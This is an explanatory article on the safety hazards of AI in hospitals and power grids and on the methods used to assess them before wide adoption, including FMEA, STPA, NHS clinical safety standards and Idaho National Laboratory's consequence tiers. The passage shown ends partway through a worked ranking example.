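# Safety hazards of AI in healthcare and energy, and how they are assessed before wide use

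## AI in hospitals and power systems, and what counts as a hazard

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks such as recognising images, predicting events or writing text. Most AI in hospitals and power companies uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples instead of having a programmer write them. Some newer systems use large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and then produce text themselves. Both industries now use AI in work where an error can injure a patient or cut off electricity. Safety assessment is the effort to find those errors, and to estimate how often and how badly they would do harm, before many people depend on the software. Data centres accounted for 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), but their effect on the grid as electrical loads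 is a separate matter.

### Uses in healthcare

Image reading is one of the oldest uses of AI in hospitals. For example, software scores a mammogram for signs of breast cancer, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Other software uses the patient's record to warn of deterioration. As new pulse readings and blood results arrive, it recalculates the chance that a ward patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse when that chance passes a threshold.

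An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. About 40% of general practitioners in the UK reportedly use one, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. Even this apparently clerical task can be hazardous, because the next doctor will treat the note as the record, including any wrong dose in it. The same article describes a University of Edinburgh study in which patients appeared less willing to disclose sensitive matters, such as past substance abuse, if they knew that AI was processing the conversation. Checking the transcript would not reveal what a patient had withheld.

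Chatbots deal with patients directly. For example, a parent might describe a child's fever and ask whether it can wait until morning. Prescribing software comes closest to treatment. It may suggest a blood thinner dose for a doctor to approve, or renew a routine prescription within limits doctors have set.

### Uses in energy

Utilities own the power lines and serve customers, while a grid operator relies on forecasts to balance supply and demand across a region. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools already in use. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and the other predicts how much power its large flexible customers will draw. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, as well as a day and a week ahead.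 ERCOT averages the results of seven machine learning models and runs a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

Fault detection in power systems often starts with camera images. *Empowering the Grid*, in POWER Magazine, gives the example of a model that scans images of equipment for a cracked utility pole or a bent switch arm, so that a crew can repair the damage before service fails.

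Security assessment here means calculating whether the grid would survive the loss of a line or a power plant, not guarding against intruders. At ERCOT, one such calculation takes so much computing that staff have to limit how many situations they study in real time, and ERCOT lists machine learning as a possible way to study more. Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding related AI tools for running the grid and for studying new connections to it.

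California ISO, the state's grid operator, began piloting an operator assistant in 2025 with the software firm Open Access Technology International, according to its *2025 year in review*. The pilot uses a large language model to help with requests to take equipment out of service for planned maintenance. The tool, named Genie, gathers information from across the operator's systems and gives staff recommendations as they vet each day's requests, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Vetting matters for safety because two requests that are harmless separately can leave a region short of transmission lines if staff approve both for the same afternoon.

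Automatic control exists mainly at the edges of the grid. One form is the virtual power plant, software that coordinates thousands of home batteries, car chargers and thermostats so that they act together like a power station. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argued in *AI for the Grid* that only recent advances in AI make coordination on that scale possible. Inside conventional power plants, Ahmed Wafi of the equipment supplier Schneider Electric recommends that AI first give advice for engineers to check, and only then take over one control loop at a time, according to POWER Magazine's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes*. A control loop adjusts something, such as a valve, in response to a measurement, such as steam temperature. For the grid as a whole, Aftab Khan, chief strategy officer of PJM, a large grid operator in the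 eastern United States, wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026) that autonomous operation is not under discussion.

In IEA surveys cited by CSIS, 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% for daily operations such as load forecasting. These figures are self-reported, and outsiders have had little to check them against. Connecticut's attorney general petitioned the state's utility regulator for a review in October 2026 because the extent of AI use by utilities there is not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). A month earlier, New York's regulator had ordered its utilities to report on their AI twice a year (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). One expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it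 did and why (Wilden, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, 2026).

### The basic terms

Safety engineers, clinicians and statisticians each brought their own vocabulary to this field. These are the terms that matter most.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition or event that could lead to harm | A sepsis alert fails to appear |
| Harm | The injury, death, damage or loss itself | The patient's kidneys fail after late treatment |
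| Risk | How likely a harm is, combined with how severe it would be | A rare tenfold dose error can outweigh a common spelling error |
| Assurance | Giving justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | A hospital tests an X-ray reader on its own scans before relying on it to sort urgent cases |
| Distribution shift | A difference between the data behind a model and the data it meets in use | A demand model from before electric cars meets an evening charging peak |
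| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to doubt | A pharmacist passes a dose because no warning appeared, although the chart shows kidney disease |
| Sensitivity | The share of true cases a test flags | 16 of 20 deteriorating patients trigger an alert: 80% |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases it correctly leaves alone | 882 of 980 stable patients trigger no alert: 90% |
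| Positive predictive value | The share of a test's alarms that are correct | 16 of 114 alerts concern a patient who is deteriorating: 14% |
| N-1 criterion | The rule that a power grid must keep working after the loss of any single major component | A line trips and its neighbours carry the extra power without overloading |

The three percentages in the table describe the same imaginary group of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are deteriorating. An alert that catches 80% of true cases and correctly ignores 90% of the rest sounds respectable. It still produces 98 false alarms for every 16 correct ones, because stable patients so greatly outnumber the others. If *p* is the share of true cases in the group, the general formula is:

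positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If the same software is used in a unit where 200 patients in 1,000 are deteriorating, the share of its alarms that are real rises from 14% to 67%. A hospital therefore cannot take this figure from another hospital's test. The share is much lower when the event is rare. If one grid condition in 10,000 is dangerous, a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity will raise about 101 alarms for every 10,000 conditions, and about one of them will be real. Operators who see a hundred false alarms for each real one may well stop checking them.

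### How these systems fail

The most obvious failure is a wrong output. Language models generate text by predicting likely next words, so they can produce fluent but false statements. These errors are called hallucinations, as AZoM explained in *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. Training data can also cause errors. Richard Stubbs, a member of the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, warned in *Regulation as an Enabler of Innovation* that unrepresentative data can reinforce existing health inequalities. Even a sound model can produce wrong outputs if its input is wrong. ERCOT traced most anomalies in its real-time market prices to bad data entering the program that dispatches power plants. Its existing rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months.

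Missing or late output is also a hazard. In the best-known case, which involved ordinary software rather than AI, the alarm system in an Ohio control room stopped working on 14 August 2003, and for a crucial period the operators did not know that they were losing power lines. An AI alert that stalls creates the same hazard, because people watching the screen cannot tell whether the system has failed or there is nothing to report.

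Sometimes people misuse output that is correct. A doctor might rely on a score meant for healthy women at routine screening to assess a patient who has a lump. Jennifer Dixon, head of the British charity the Health Foundation, argued in *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead* that assessors have to ask how people use a product in practice, including whether they adopt unsafe workarounds. She added that such questions may be outside the remit of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK.

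An AI model's accuracy can decline gradually. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said that AI products learn, adapt and drift after approval, Eastern Eye reported. Even a fixed model can become less accurate as patients, scanners and treatment habits change. ERCOT expects to retune its models continuously because the grid is also changing, at times very quickly.

A supplier's update can change an AI system's performance abruptly. The law firm Mills & Reeve noted in *AI In Healthcare* (2026) that the UK commission treats software updates as one reason performance varies after approval. If the supplier does not announce the update, a hospital may have careful test results for a version it no longer runs.

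Finally, sites that use the same AI model can all make the same error. Ten copies of one program will miss the same tumours, whereas ten radiologists will tend to miss different ones. On a power grid, suppose ten areas of equal size each forecast demand with a typical error of 3%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is about 1%. If all ten areas use the same model and it underestimates demand on a cold evening by 3%, the total is also 3% too low, and a grid operator who planned reserves for a 1% error will run short.

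An early official attempt to sort such dangers came on 29 April 2024, when the US Department of Energy published *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024). The department named four categories of risk:

- unintentional failure modes of AI
- adversarial attacks against AI, such as false sensor readings that mislead a model
- hostile applications of AI, in which attackers use it as a weapon
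- compromise of the AI software supply chain, meaning tampering with a component before the buyer receives it

Three of the four categories mainly concern attackers. Nearly all the hazards described above have to go in the remaining category, and some fit it badly. For example, a doctor misapplying a correct score is not a failure of the AI, and a supplier's well-meant update can create a supply chain problem without an attacker.

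Later work mostly adds detail to that crowded category. CSIS added that grid operators find it hard to verify an opaque model's output before acting on it, and that joining one very complex system to another may create failures that neither has alone. New York officials listed misconfiguration and fabricated information among their concerns, according to WXXI News. In healthcare, the law firm Gowling WLG wrote in *AI In Healthcare* (2026) that a product may perform differently depending on the data, workflows and people around it, so a single assessment before sale may give too little assurance. Researchers have also begun to sort grid uses into consequence tiers according to how bad a failure would be.

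### How harm arises in each sector

Clinical harm usually affects one patient at a time and can be very hard to recognise. A patient with sepsis may die after an alert comes three hours late, but many patients with sepsis die even with prompt treatment, so nobody at the bedside can tell whether the delay caused the death. The evidence appears only when someone compares large groups of patients treated with and without the software. Hospitals see the same conditions every day, so they have enough patients for this comparison and an evaluator can count hundreds of errors, but linking an error to an injury is difficult.

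In power systems, by contrast, everyone notices a blackout, and engineers can usually reconstruct its course from recordings. But large blackouts are rare, partly because operators must keep enough spare capacity to absorb any single loss (the N-1 criterion). Serious damage usually takes several failures together. When one line trips, its power shifts immediately to neighbouring lines, and if those overload and trip too, the failure can spread faster than people can respond. The 2003 blackout, the largest in US history, affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. An AI tool might give poor advice for years without consequence, until it coincides with a heatwave and a broken transformer. A clean operating record is therefore weak evidence of safety on a grid, so assessors rely heavily on simulation.

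The contrast has exceptions. A faulty program used in a hundred hospitals can injure many people, even though each injury appears to be an isolated case. A brief local power cut can kill one person on a home ventilator.

### Assessment before adoption as a research aim

Developers and regulators tested medical and grid software long before 2024, but public funding to study the hazards of the most capable general-purpose AI in particular industries, ahead of its wide adoption there, was new that year. The British government announced £8.5 million for this research at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The first phase offered £4 million, in grants of up to £200,000 for about 20 projects, and its aims included identifying the critical risks of adopting such AI in healthcare and energy services, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The AI Safety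 Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute), which was in charge, called the field systemic AI safety, meaning the study of risks that arise from how society deploys AI, beyond what any single model can do.

Healthcare is better represented than energy among the 20 grants, for which more than 300 applicants competed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists a project on the oversight of language models in clinical care, led by Haris Shuaib of the company Newton's Tree. No project title mentions energy. The closest project is a study of safe AI for high-hazard environments, which the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is running with the firm Emlyn Square.

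## Hazard analysis of clinical work

The first safety check on a clinical AI system is usually a written analysis. A team describes the work step by step, considers how each step could go wrong, and records causes, consequences and possible safeguards. This puts no patient at risk and needs no finished software, so the team can do it while the design is still easy to change. Methods differ mainly in how they divide up the work, and the division affects which hazards the team notices.

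### An AI that checks prostate biopsies

Paige Prostate Suite is software that looks for cancer in prostate tissue. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analyses how it fitted into the work of one NHS trust. Clinicians take needle samples from several parts of the prostate, and the laboratory slices, stains and scans them. The software labels each slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it highlights the single point most likely to be cancer, adds a map that fades out the apparently healthy tissue, and estimates the Gleason score, a grade for how aggressive a tumour looks. A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, can click a button to see these results and then makes the diagnosis.

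The team identified eight hazards using Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). In this method, analysts follow information through a system and apply five guide words to each flow: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. Omission meant the software did not flag a slide with cancer, commission meant it flagged a healthy one, and late meant a delayed result. Early had no practical meaning here. The other five hazards were types of incorrect output: a highlighted point on healthy tissue, three kinds of faulty map, and a Gleason score that differed from the pathologist's.

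If the software fails to flag a slide that shows cancer, a correct flag on another slide can still lead to the right diagnosis, because this hospital spreads each sample over two slides and most patients have several samples. The failure is serious when the software flags none of a patient's slides and the pathologist also sees nothing. The analysts could judge severity only because they knew how the hospital combined slides into a diagnosis.

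They then applied the same guide words to the computer systems, with help from the pathology department's IT manager. The hospital did not want the software to receive patients' identities, so its systems removed them before sending a slide and matched the result to the patient afterwards. An error in this process could give one man another man's result. As a safeguard, the hospital's record system creates a unique link to the results for each patient.

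### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) began in engineering and is now common in hospitals. A failure mode is one way in which a step can fail. The team scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and detectability (D). A high detectability score, confusingly, means that the failure is hard to notice. Multiplying the three gives a figure between 1 and 1,000:

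risk priority number = S × O × D

Suppose a team scores two failures in the biopsy example and investigates anything above 125.

| Failure | S | O | D | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses the only slide with cancer | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| The map marks healthy tissue around a real tumour | 4 | 7 | 5 | 140 |

The team would investigate the untidy map but not the missed cancer. The main objection to FMEA is that multiplying the scores can give a severe failure a low priority because it is rare.

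Multiplying the scores is also doubtful, because they are ranks. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. If the team had labelled its two highest levels of severity 20 and 21 instead of 9 and 10, the order of severity would be the same, but the missed cancer would score 200 and move to the top. Very different failures can also get the same total score, because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products.

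In practice, a more severe failure can get a lower risk priority number than a less severe one. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) studied software that plans radiotherapy. One failure was that people other than cancer specialists might approve prescriptions. It had a severity of 9 but a risk priority number of 90, because the team thought staff would easily notice it. Another was that nobody was assigned to check the software's outlines of organs and tumours. It had a severity of 6 but a risk priority number of 192, which exceeded the cut-off of 125.

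Cut-offs for high risk vary too. The review *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* lists children's hospital studies with cut-offs from 65 to 212.5, though not all used the same scales. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, the team chose 100 partly to keep the number of failures manageable. FMEA is still a quick way to sort a long list of failures, and a team can avoid overlooking a severe failure with a low product by reviewing every failure above a set severity.

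### Human errors, task by task

In the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), analysts break a person's job into small tasks and classify each as acting, checking, retrieving information, communicating or selecting. Each type has a standard list of errors. For a check, the list includes leaving it out, doing only part of it, doing it at the wrong time and checking the wrong thing. The analysts keep the errors that seem credible, then note the consequence of each, whether a later step could catch it, how likely and how serious it is, and what might prevent it.

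In the biopsy example, one task is to compare the tissue with the software's output. A pathologist might look only at the highlighted point and skip the rest of the slide. They might also open the results before forming their own view, or compare the tissue with the map for a neighbouring slide. An additional stain could catch some of these errors, but only if the pathologist is uncertain enough to order it.

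SHERPA gives designers specific errors to prevent, but it treats errors one at a time and assumes each task has a correct form. If a pathologist reorders work to get through a backlog, SHERPA counts this as an error, even if it is how the department normally copes.

### Normal variation in linked activities

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel based the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which he developed, on the idea that people constantly adapt to shortages of time, staff and information. These adaptations usually make the work succeed, but occasionally several combine badly.

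Analysts describe each activity by six features: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, its timing, and whatever controls it, such as a protocol. They link the output of one activity to the features of others. They then consider how each output varies on an ordinary day and trace what happens when these variations combine.

Suppose a short-staffed laboratory scans some slides slightly out of focus, though a pathologist can still read them. That afternoon the pathologist has a long list and reads faster than usual because the software will also check each slide. Jia and colleagues name blurred slides as a possible cause of missed cancers, so the software may miss more cancers while the pathologist is relying on it more than usual. Every step was within its normal range, so an FMEA team looking for a failed step might not have listed any of them.

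FRAM does not rank hazards or estimate their probability, so it is more useful for understanding a workflow than for deciding which hazards to fix first. It also depends on honest accounts from the people who do the work, and its diagrams soon become hard to read.

### Unsafe control actions and missing feedback

In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, analysts treat safety as a problem of control. They first name the losses to prevent, such as a late cancer diagnosis. They then draw who or what controls each process, what instructions it gives and what feedback it gets. An instruction can be unsafe in four ways:

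- the controller does not give it when it is needed
- the controller gives it when it is dangerous
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long

Finally, the analysts work out why a sensible controller might do any of these things. Often the cause is a mistaken picture of the situation.

Signing a report that says "no cancer" is a control action, and it is unsafe if the software has not yet processed every slide. A pathologist might sign too early, believing that no warning means the slides are clear. Paige's software displays an explicit message when it finds nothing suspicious, which helps pathologists tell a clear slide from an unprocessed one. An analyst would still want to know whether pathologists can see that difference when only one slide out of a dozen is unprocessed.

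STPA also covers managers' decisions. A department that keeps using the software after an update is taking a control action, and it needs feedback about cancers found later in men whose biopsies looked clear. Without that feedback, the department cannot tell whether performance has fallen. Like FRAM, STPA does not estimate likelihoods, and an analysis of a large system can identify hundreds of possible unsafe actions.

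### Using several methods on the same work

Few studies have applied several methods to the same clinical work. The University of York's SAM project (final report 2022) applied three methods to the same clinical scenarios. A later York study, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), applied SHARD and STPA to a prototype robot that supports women with limited upper-body strength during a mammogram. Staff cannot hold the patient because of the radiation.

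The researchers used SHARD to identify technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to identify unsafe actions that arise as people use the robot. Many of the hazards came from people or machines acting too early or otherwise at the wrong time, or from someone misreading what the robot was doing. Broken parts were less prominent. The researchers consider FMEA less suitable for hazards of timing and misreading because it concentrates on component failures. They used the hazards they found to set design requirements, so that safety would depend less on a person reacting at the right moment.

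The study supports using more than one method, but it cannot show what either would have found alone, because the same project team applied both to its own design and used them for different purposes. A fair comparison of the two would give separate teams the same workflow and the same number of hours, then check the hazards they listed against later incidents.

### The NHS clinical safety process

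In England, two NHS standards formalise hazard analysis. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use them. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the manufacturer assesses its product and gives the results to the hospital or general practice, which then assesses how it will set up and use the product. Each side appoints a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with training in risk management, who may run workshops to find hazards.

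The results go into a hazard log, a running record of hazards, their causes, their ratings and the measures taken against them. The log supports a safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its setting. For the biopsy software, one entry would be a missed cancer. Its causes would include a blurred slide and a slide matched to the wrong patient. The safeguards would include the unique link, training, and the rule that the pathologist makes the final decision.

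Assessors rate each hazard with a matrix. This version comes from a safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A rating of 1 needs no further action. A 2 is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth. A 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A 4 or 5 is unacceptable.

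The death of one patient counts as major, so a fatal missed cancer is rated 3 if the assessors think its likelihood is low and 2 if they think it is very low. The matrix defines "low" as something that could occur but usually will not, and "very low" as a negligible or nearly negligible possibility. Neither definition includes a number, so two careful teams could easily disagree on the rating.

The rating also depends on how many patients are harmed. Several deaths count as catastrophic, which raises the rating of a low-likelihood hazard from 3 to 4, which is unacceptable. A fault in shared software can affect many patients, so the rating may depend on whether the assessors consider one biopsy or a year of biopsies.

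A risk matrix avoids multiplying ranks, but it can still give unlike hazards the same rating. Jia and colleagues rated both a missed cancer and a map that marks too much tissue as "moderate" overall, although the missed cancer was more severe and the faulty map more likely.

NHS England has been reviewing both standards but had not replaced the 2018 versions when its consultation closed on 11 September 2026, the date given on the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists AI among the technologies whose risks the current standards do not adequately address. All 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 named AI governance as a gap. They wanted the standards to stay mandatory, with stronger checks on compliance.

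Although these two standards are called "mandatory", health bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" the existing versions. Since July 2025 the law has allowed for information standards with which health bodies must comply, and a change in February 2026 made it possible to extend that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these stronger powers.

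### Explanations as safety evidence

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding the results of explanation techniques to the documents that the NHS process already requires. This would provide evidence about how a model reaches its outputs, with no need to wait for new standards. One such technique, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Another, LIME, builds a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single case.

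Gigiu proposed using these results at five points: finding hazards, validating the model, checking that clinicians can understand the explanations, justifying the safeguards, and monitoring after release. In the example, a simulated sepsis warning system, SHAP shows that predictions depend heavily on age and white blood cell count, and too little on breathing rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. The system might therefore miss unusual cases. The team records this as a new hazard, retrains the model with additional data and repeats the analysis.

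SHAP and LIME can produce different explanations when someone changes the sampling or the settings, so a shift in them might mean that the model has changed or only that the technique is unstable. Gigiu acknowledges this and recommends measuring how stable the explanations are and treating them as supporting evidence alongside ordinary performance tests. Nobody has yet tried the scheme in a working NHS service.

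The biopsy software highlights a point on the slide, which Jia and colleagues list as a safeguard against false alarms because the pathologist can look there and see healthy tissue. They also list a wrongly placed highlight as a hazard. The pathologist can at least compare the highlight with the slide, but a nurse who sees that a sepsis score "depended on lactate" has no similar way to check. Explanations therefore seem good enough to justify adding a hazard to the log, since a strange pattern is a reason to test further, but they don't justify removing one, because a model can have a plausible explanation and still be wrong.

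### Predicted hazards and actual events

Hospitals rarely publish comparisons between the hazards they predicted and what later happened. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for a radiotherapy machine introduced at University Hospital Würzburg in Germany. The machine scans the patient at each session, uses AI to outline organs, and adjusts the treatment plan while the patient waits. Before treatment began in 2022, an FMEA team listed 122 failure modes.

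In the first year, the hospital delivered 400 adjusted sessions, and staff recorded 126 irregularities on the machine, 66 of them related to the adjustments. Routine checks caught most of the problems. Many, but not all, were already on the list. In one case, the treatment area barely fitted the machine's field in the original plan. It no longer fitted after the patient's position or anatomy changed, and the machine could not extend the field during the session.

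The team had also underestimated how often some planning problems would occur. Other risks came from changes the hospital had made to improve the workflow. Staff now had to enter each treatment by hand in a second record system, and if they forgot, a patient could receive the wrong number of sessions. This was the second-highest risk in the new ranking and had not appeared in the original one.

Even a year of records gives little information about rare failures. If a failure never occurs in 400 sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% (3 ÷ 400, at 95% confidence). The update took about 100 hours of meetings and scoring, and the researchers estimate that preparation took about another 100, so a small clinic could struggle to repeat the work after every software update.

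Language models might reduce that work or suggest hazards that a team has overlooked. Nair and colleagues had a group of medical physicists, engineers and software developers question four models about the radiotherapy planning software. The models' answers included 190 possible failures. The group removed 67 duplicates and 44 that were irrelevant or meaningless, which left 79 that earlier expert analyses of the software had not listed.

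Three of the 79 failures passed the cut-off of 125, and all three concerned responsibility. In the highest-ranked failure, staff skip a check because they assume the software or a colleague has already done it. Experts had included a very similar failure in an earlier analysis but attributed it to automation bias, so it is debatable how new this one was.

The study does not show that the models were better than people. Everyone in the group had at least three years' experience with the software, and they guided the models with repeated questions. No comparison group spent the same time thinking without the models. The models were also poor at scoring, with an average risk priority number of 110, against 36 when the experts scored the same failures. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

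The researchers also showed the ten highest-ranked failures to two groups of users in South Africa who had not taken part in the scoring. Both groups thought the failures of responsibility were possible but less likely in their own clinics, where medical physicists check each plan and a cancer specialist reviews it again. They also raised a practical concern about accidentally exporting the wrong version of a plan, a failure the experts had ranked ninth.

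## Scoring and ranking AI uses in power systems

The radiotherapy team in Würzburg spent about 100 hours on meetings and scoring to update the hazard list for one machine. A power company may be considering dozens of AI tools at once, and a national regulator could face thousands, so both need a quicker way to decide which tools deserve that much attention. One approach is to score each use by the damage a failure could do, and another is to rank tools against each other by their characteristics. Both methods are simple enough to do by hand, which makes their weaknesses easy to find.

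### Four consequence tiers

Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, has developed Cognito, a planning method for utilities considering adopting AI. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) sorts 25 uses of AI into four consequence tiers, according to how bad a failure would be.

| Tier | Example | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Predicting when equipment will need maintenance | Engineers have weeks or months to check the prediction, and routine maintenance continues anyway |
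| Moderate | Forecasting demand and renewable generation | Operators have hours or a day to correct an error, which mostly costs money |
| High | Detecting wildfires from camera images | A missed fire can kill people, and a false alarm can lead a utility to cut off power to people who depend on it medically |
| Highest | Changing the settings of grid protection automatically | The system acts within milliseconds or seconds, so nobody can check its decision first |

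The rating depends on how much damage a mistake could do and whether a person has time to catch it. For example, an AI tool may work out the order in which crews should open and close switches. In the catalogue, this task is low-consequence for planning maintenance but high-consequence for restoring power after a storm.

Some ratings are debatable. Forecasting fits the moderate tier reasonably well if only one forecast is wrong, but less well if neighbouring areas share a model and therefore its errors. One entry in the highest tier oddly combines fully autonomous control with language models that only recommend actions to control room staff. The stated reason for the rating is the lack of human oversight, which does not apply to models that only give advice.

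The tiers come from an earlier paper by the same laboratory, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025). The paper derived them largely by considering what would happen if an attacker tampered with each tool, for instance by feeding it false sensor readings. It warned that a use rated moderate at one company might deserve a high rating at another, depending on how the tool connects to the company's other systems and how much the company relies on it. A tier is therefore only a starting point for assessing a particular installation.

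### Adding up nine scores

Cognito's next step is meant to capture those local differences. In the online version, Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, the tier represents the risk inherent in the application, while the next step covers the risk for the organisation that wants to use it. Staff score the consequences of a failure from 0 (no impact) to 5 (high impact) in nine categories and add up the scores. A total of 0–15 is low risk, 16–30 is medium and 31–45 is high. These "risk" levels measure only how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is.

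Jones and colleagues require a deeper analysis only for uses whose total puts them at medium or high risk. In that analysis, staff write down which decisions the AI will make and which will stay with people. They then consider three ways the system could fail: being unavailable, inaccurate or too slow. Stewart and colleagues use several tools to show how the effects of these failures differ. If fault-locating software is unavailable, staff can probably find the fault by hand, but if it is inaccurate, a crew may dig in the wrong place. A delay hardly matters in long-term planning, but a tool meant to detect a falling power line before it starts a fire is useless if it is too slow.

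Adding the scores can exempt a very dangerous use from this analysis. The table shows three imaginary failures.

| Category | Severe outage, with zeros elsewhere | Repair robot kills a worker | Customer data leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers without power | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of the outage | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Damage to equipment | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Loss of critical data | 0 | 0 | 2 |
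| Cost | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Reliability statistics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reputation | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **15 (low)** | **14 (low)** | **17 (medium)** |

The first case gets the maximum score for load loss, outage duration and safety, but its total is still "low". This example is extreme, because a long outage would also be expensive and would worsen the reliability statistics, which utilities calculate from the number and length of power cuts. The robot accident is more realistic. A death that does not interrupt the power supply adds points in only a few categories, whereas one large outage can add points in five.

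The tier offers some protection against this. Staff copy it onto the same score sheet, where repair robots would still be rated "high" and automatic protection "highest". Jones and colleagues also list a missing risk assessment for a medium- or high-consequence use as a warning sign. But the score sheet has no rule for cases where the tier and the total conflict. A utility could solve this by doing the deeper analysis whenever the tier is high or any safety score is 5, much as hospital teams can review every severe failure regardless of its risk priority number.

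The range of possible totals is also unclear. The workbook gives it as 0–45 in one place and 9–45 in another, while the online tool gives it as 1–45. If the lowest score in each category were 1, the severe outage would total 21 and count as medium risk.

The workbook's nine categories differ slightly from those in the 2025 paper. Stewart and colleagues treated the size and length of an outage as one criterion, which the workbook splits in two. The workbook also omits their criterion for how hard it would be for people to understand the system's behaviour, although it was the one most specific to AI.

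Both documents also cover the risk of not using AI. Stewart and colleagues rated the consequences of going without it as high for fault detection, because manual methods may not keep up with many faults at once, but only moderate for automatic grid control. This comparison is optional in the workbook, but it is useful because a tool with serious hazards may still be safer than the overstretched staff it would assist.

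### Ranking six systems by their characteristics

*AI systems in the energy sector*, published in the *International Journal of Electrical Power & Energy Systems* in June 2026, presents a method for comparing AI systems with each other. Heymann, Huang and colleagues designed it for companies and regulators to use on very large numbers of systems. They estimate that Switzerland alone could have 3,000 to 6,000, if each of its more than 600 electricity market participants used five to ten. Assessors therefore answer only seven yes/no questions about each system, and "yes" always means more risk.

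They tried the method on six systems for electricity transmission:

- a tool that European grid operators use to forecast demand
- a program that finds rules to explain expected power shortages in market simulations
- a stability checker that judges, in near real time, whether the grid would survive a fault
- a language model tool that helps staff handle requests to connect renewable power plants
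- a Swiss government tool that estimates electricity savings from about 10,000 smart meter profiles
- an experimental system that would control the layout of the grid automatically

To turn the answers into a ranking, they used PROMETHEE II, an established method for comparing options on several criteria. It compares every pair of systems. For systems *a* and *b* and criterion *j*:

Pⱼ(a, b) = 1 if *a* has a "no" and *b* has a "yes", and 0 otherwise

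Each criterion has a weight wⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The overall preference for *a* over *b* is the total weight of the criteria on which *a* does better:

π(a, b) = Σⱼ wⱼ × Pⱼ(a, b)

With *m* systems, the positive flow of *a* is its average preference over the others, and the negative flow is their average preference over *a*:

φ⁺(a) = Σ π(a, b) ÷ (m − 1)

φ⁻(a) = Σ π(b, a) ÷ (m − 1)

Both sums run over all the other systems *b*. The net flow, φ(a) = φ⁺(a) − φ⁻(a), lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means less risk relative to the other systems.

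For example, the demand forecasting tool gains one fifth of a point on each criterion for every system it beats and loses one fifth for every system that beats it.

| Criterion | Forecasting tool | Systems with the opposite answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses data from human observation or reports | No | 1 | +0.2 |
| Uses real-time data | No | 3 | +0.6 |
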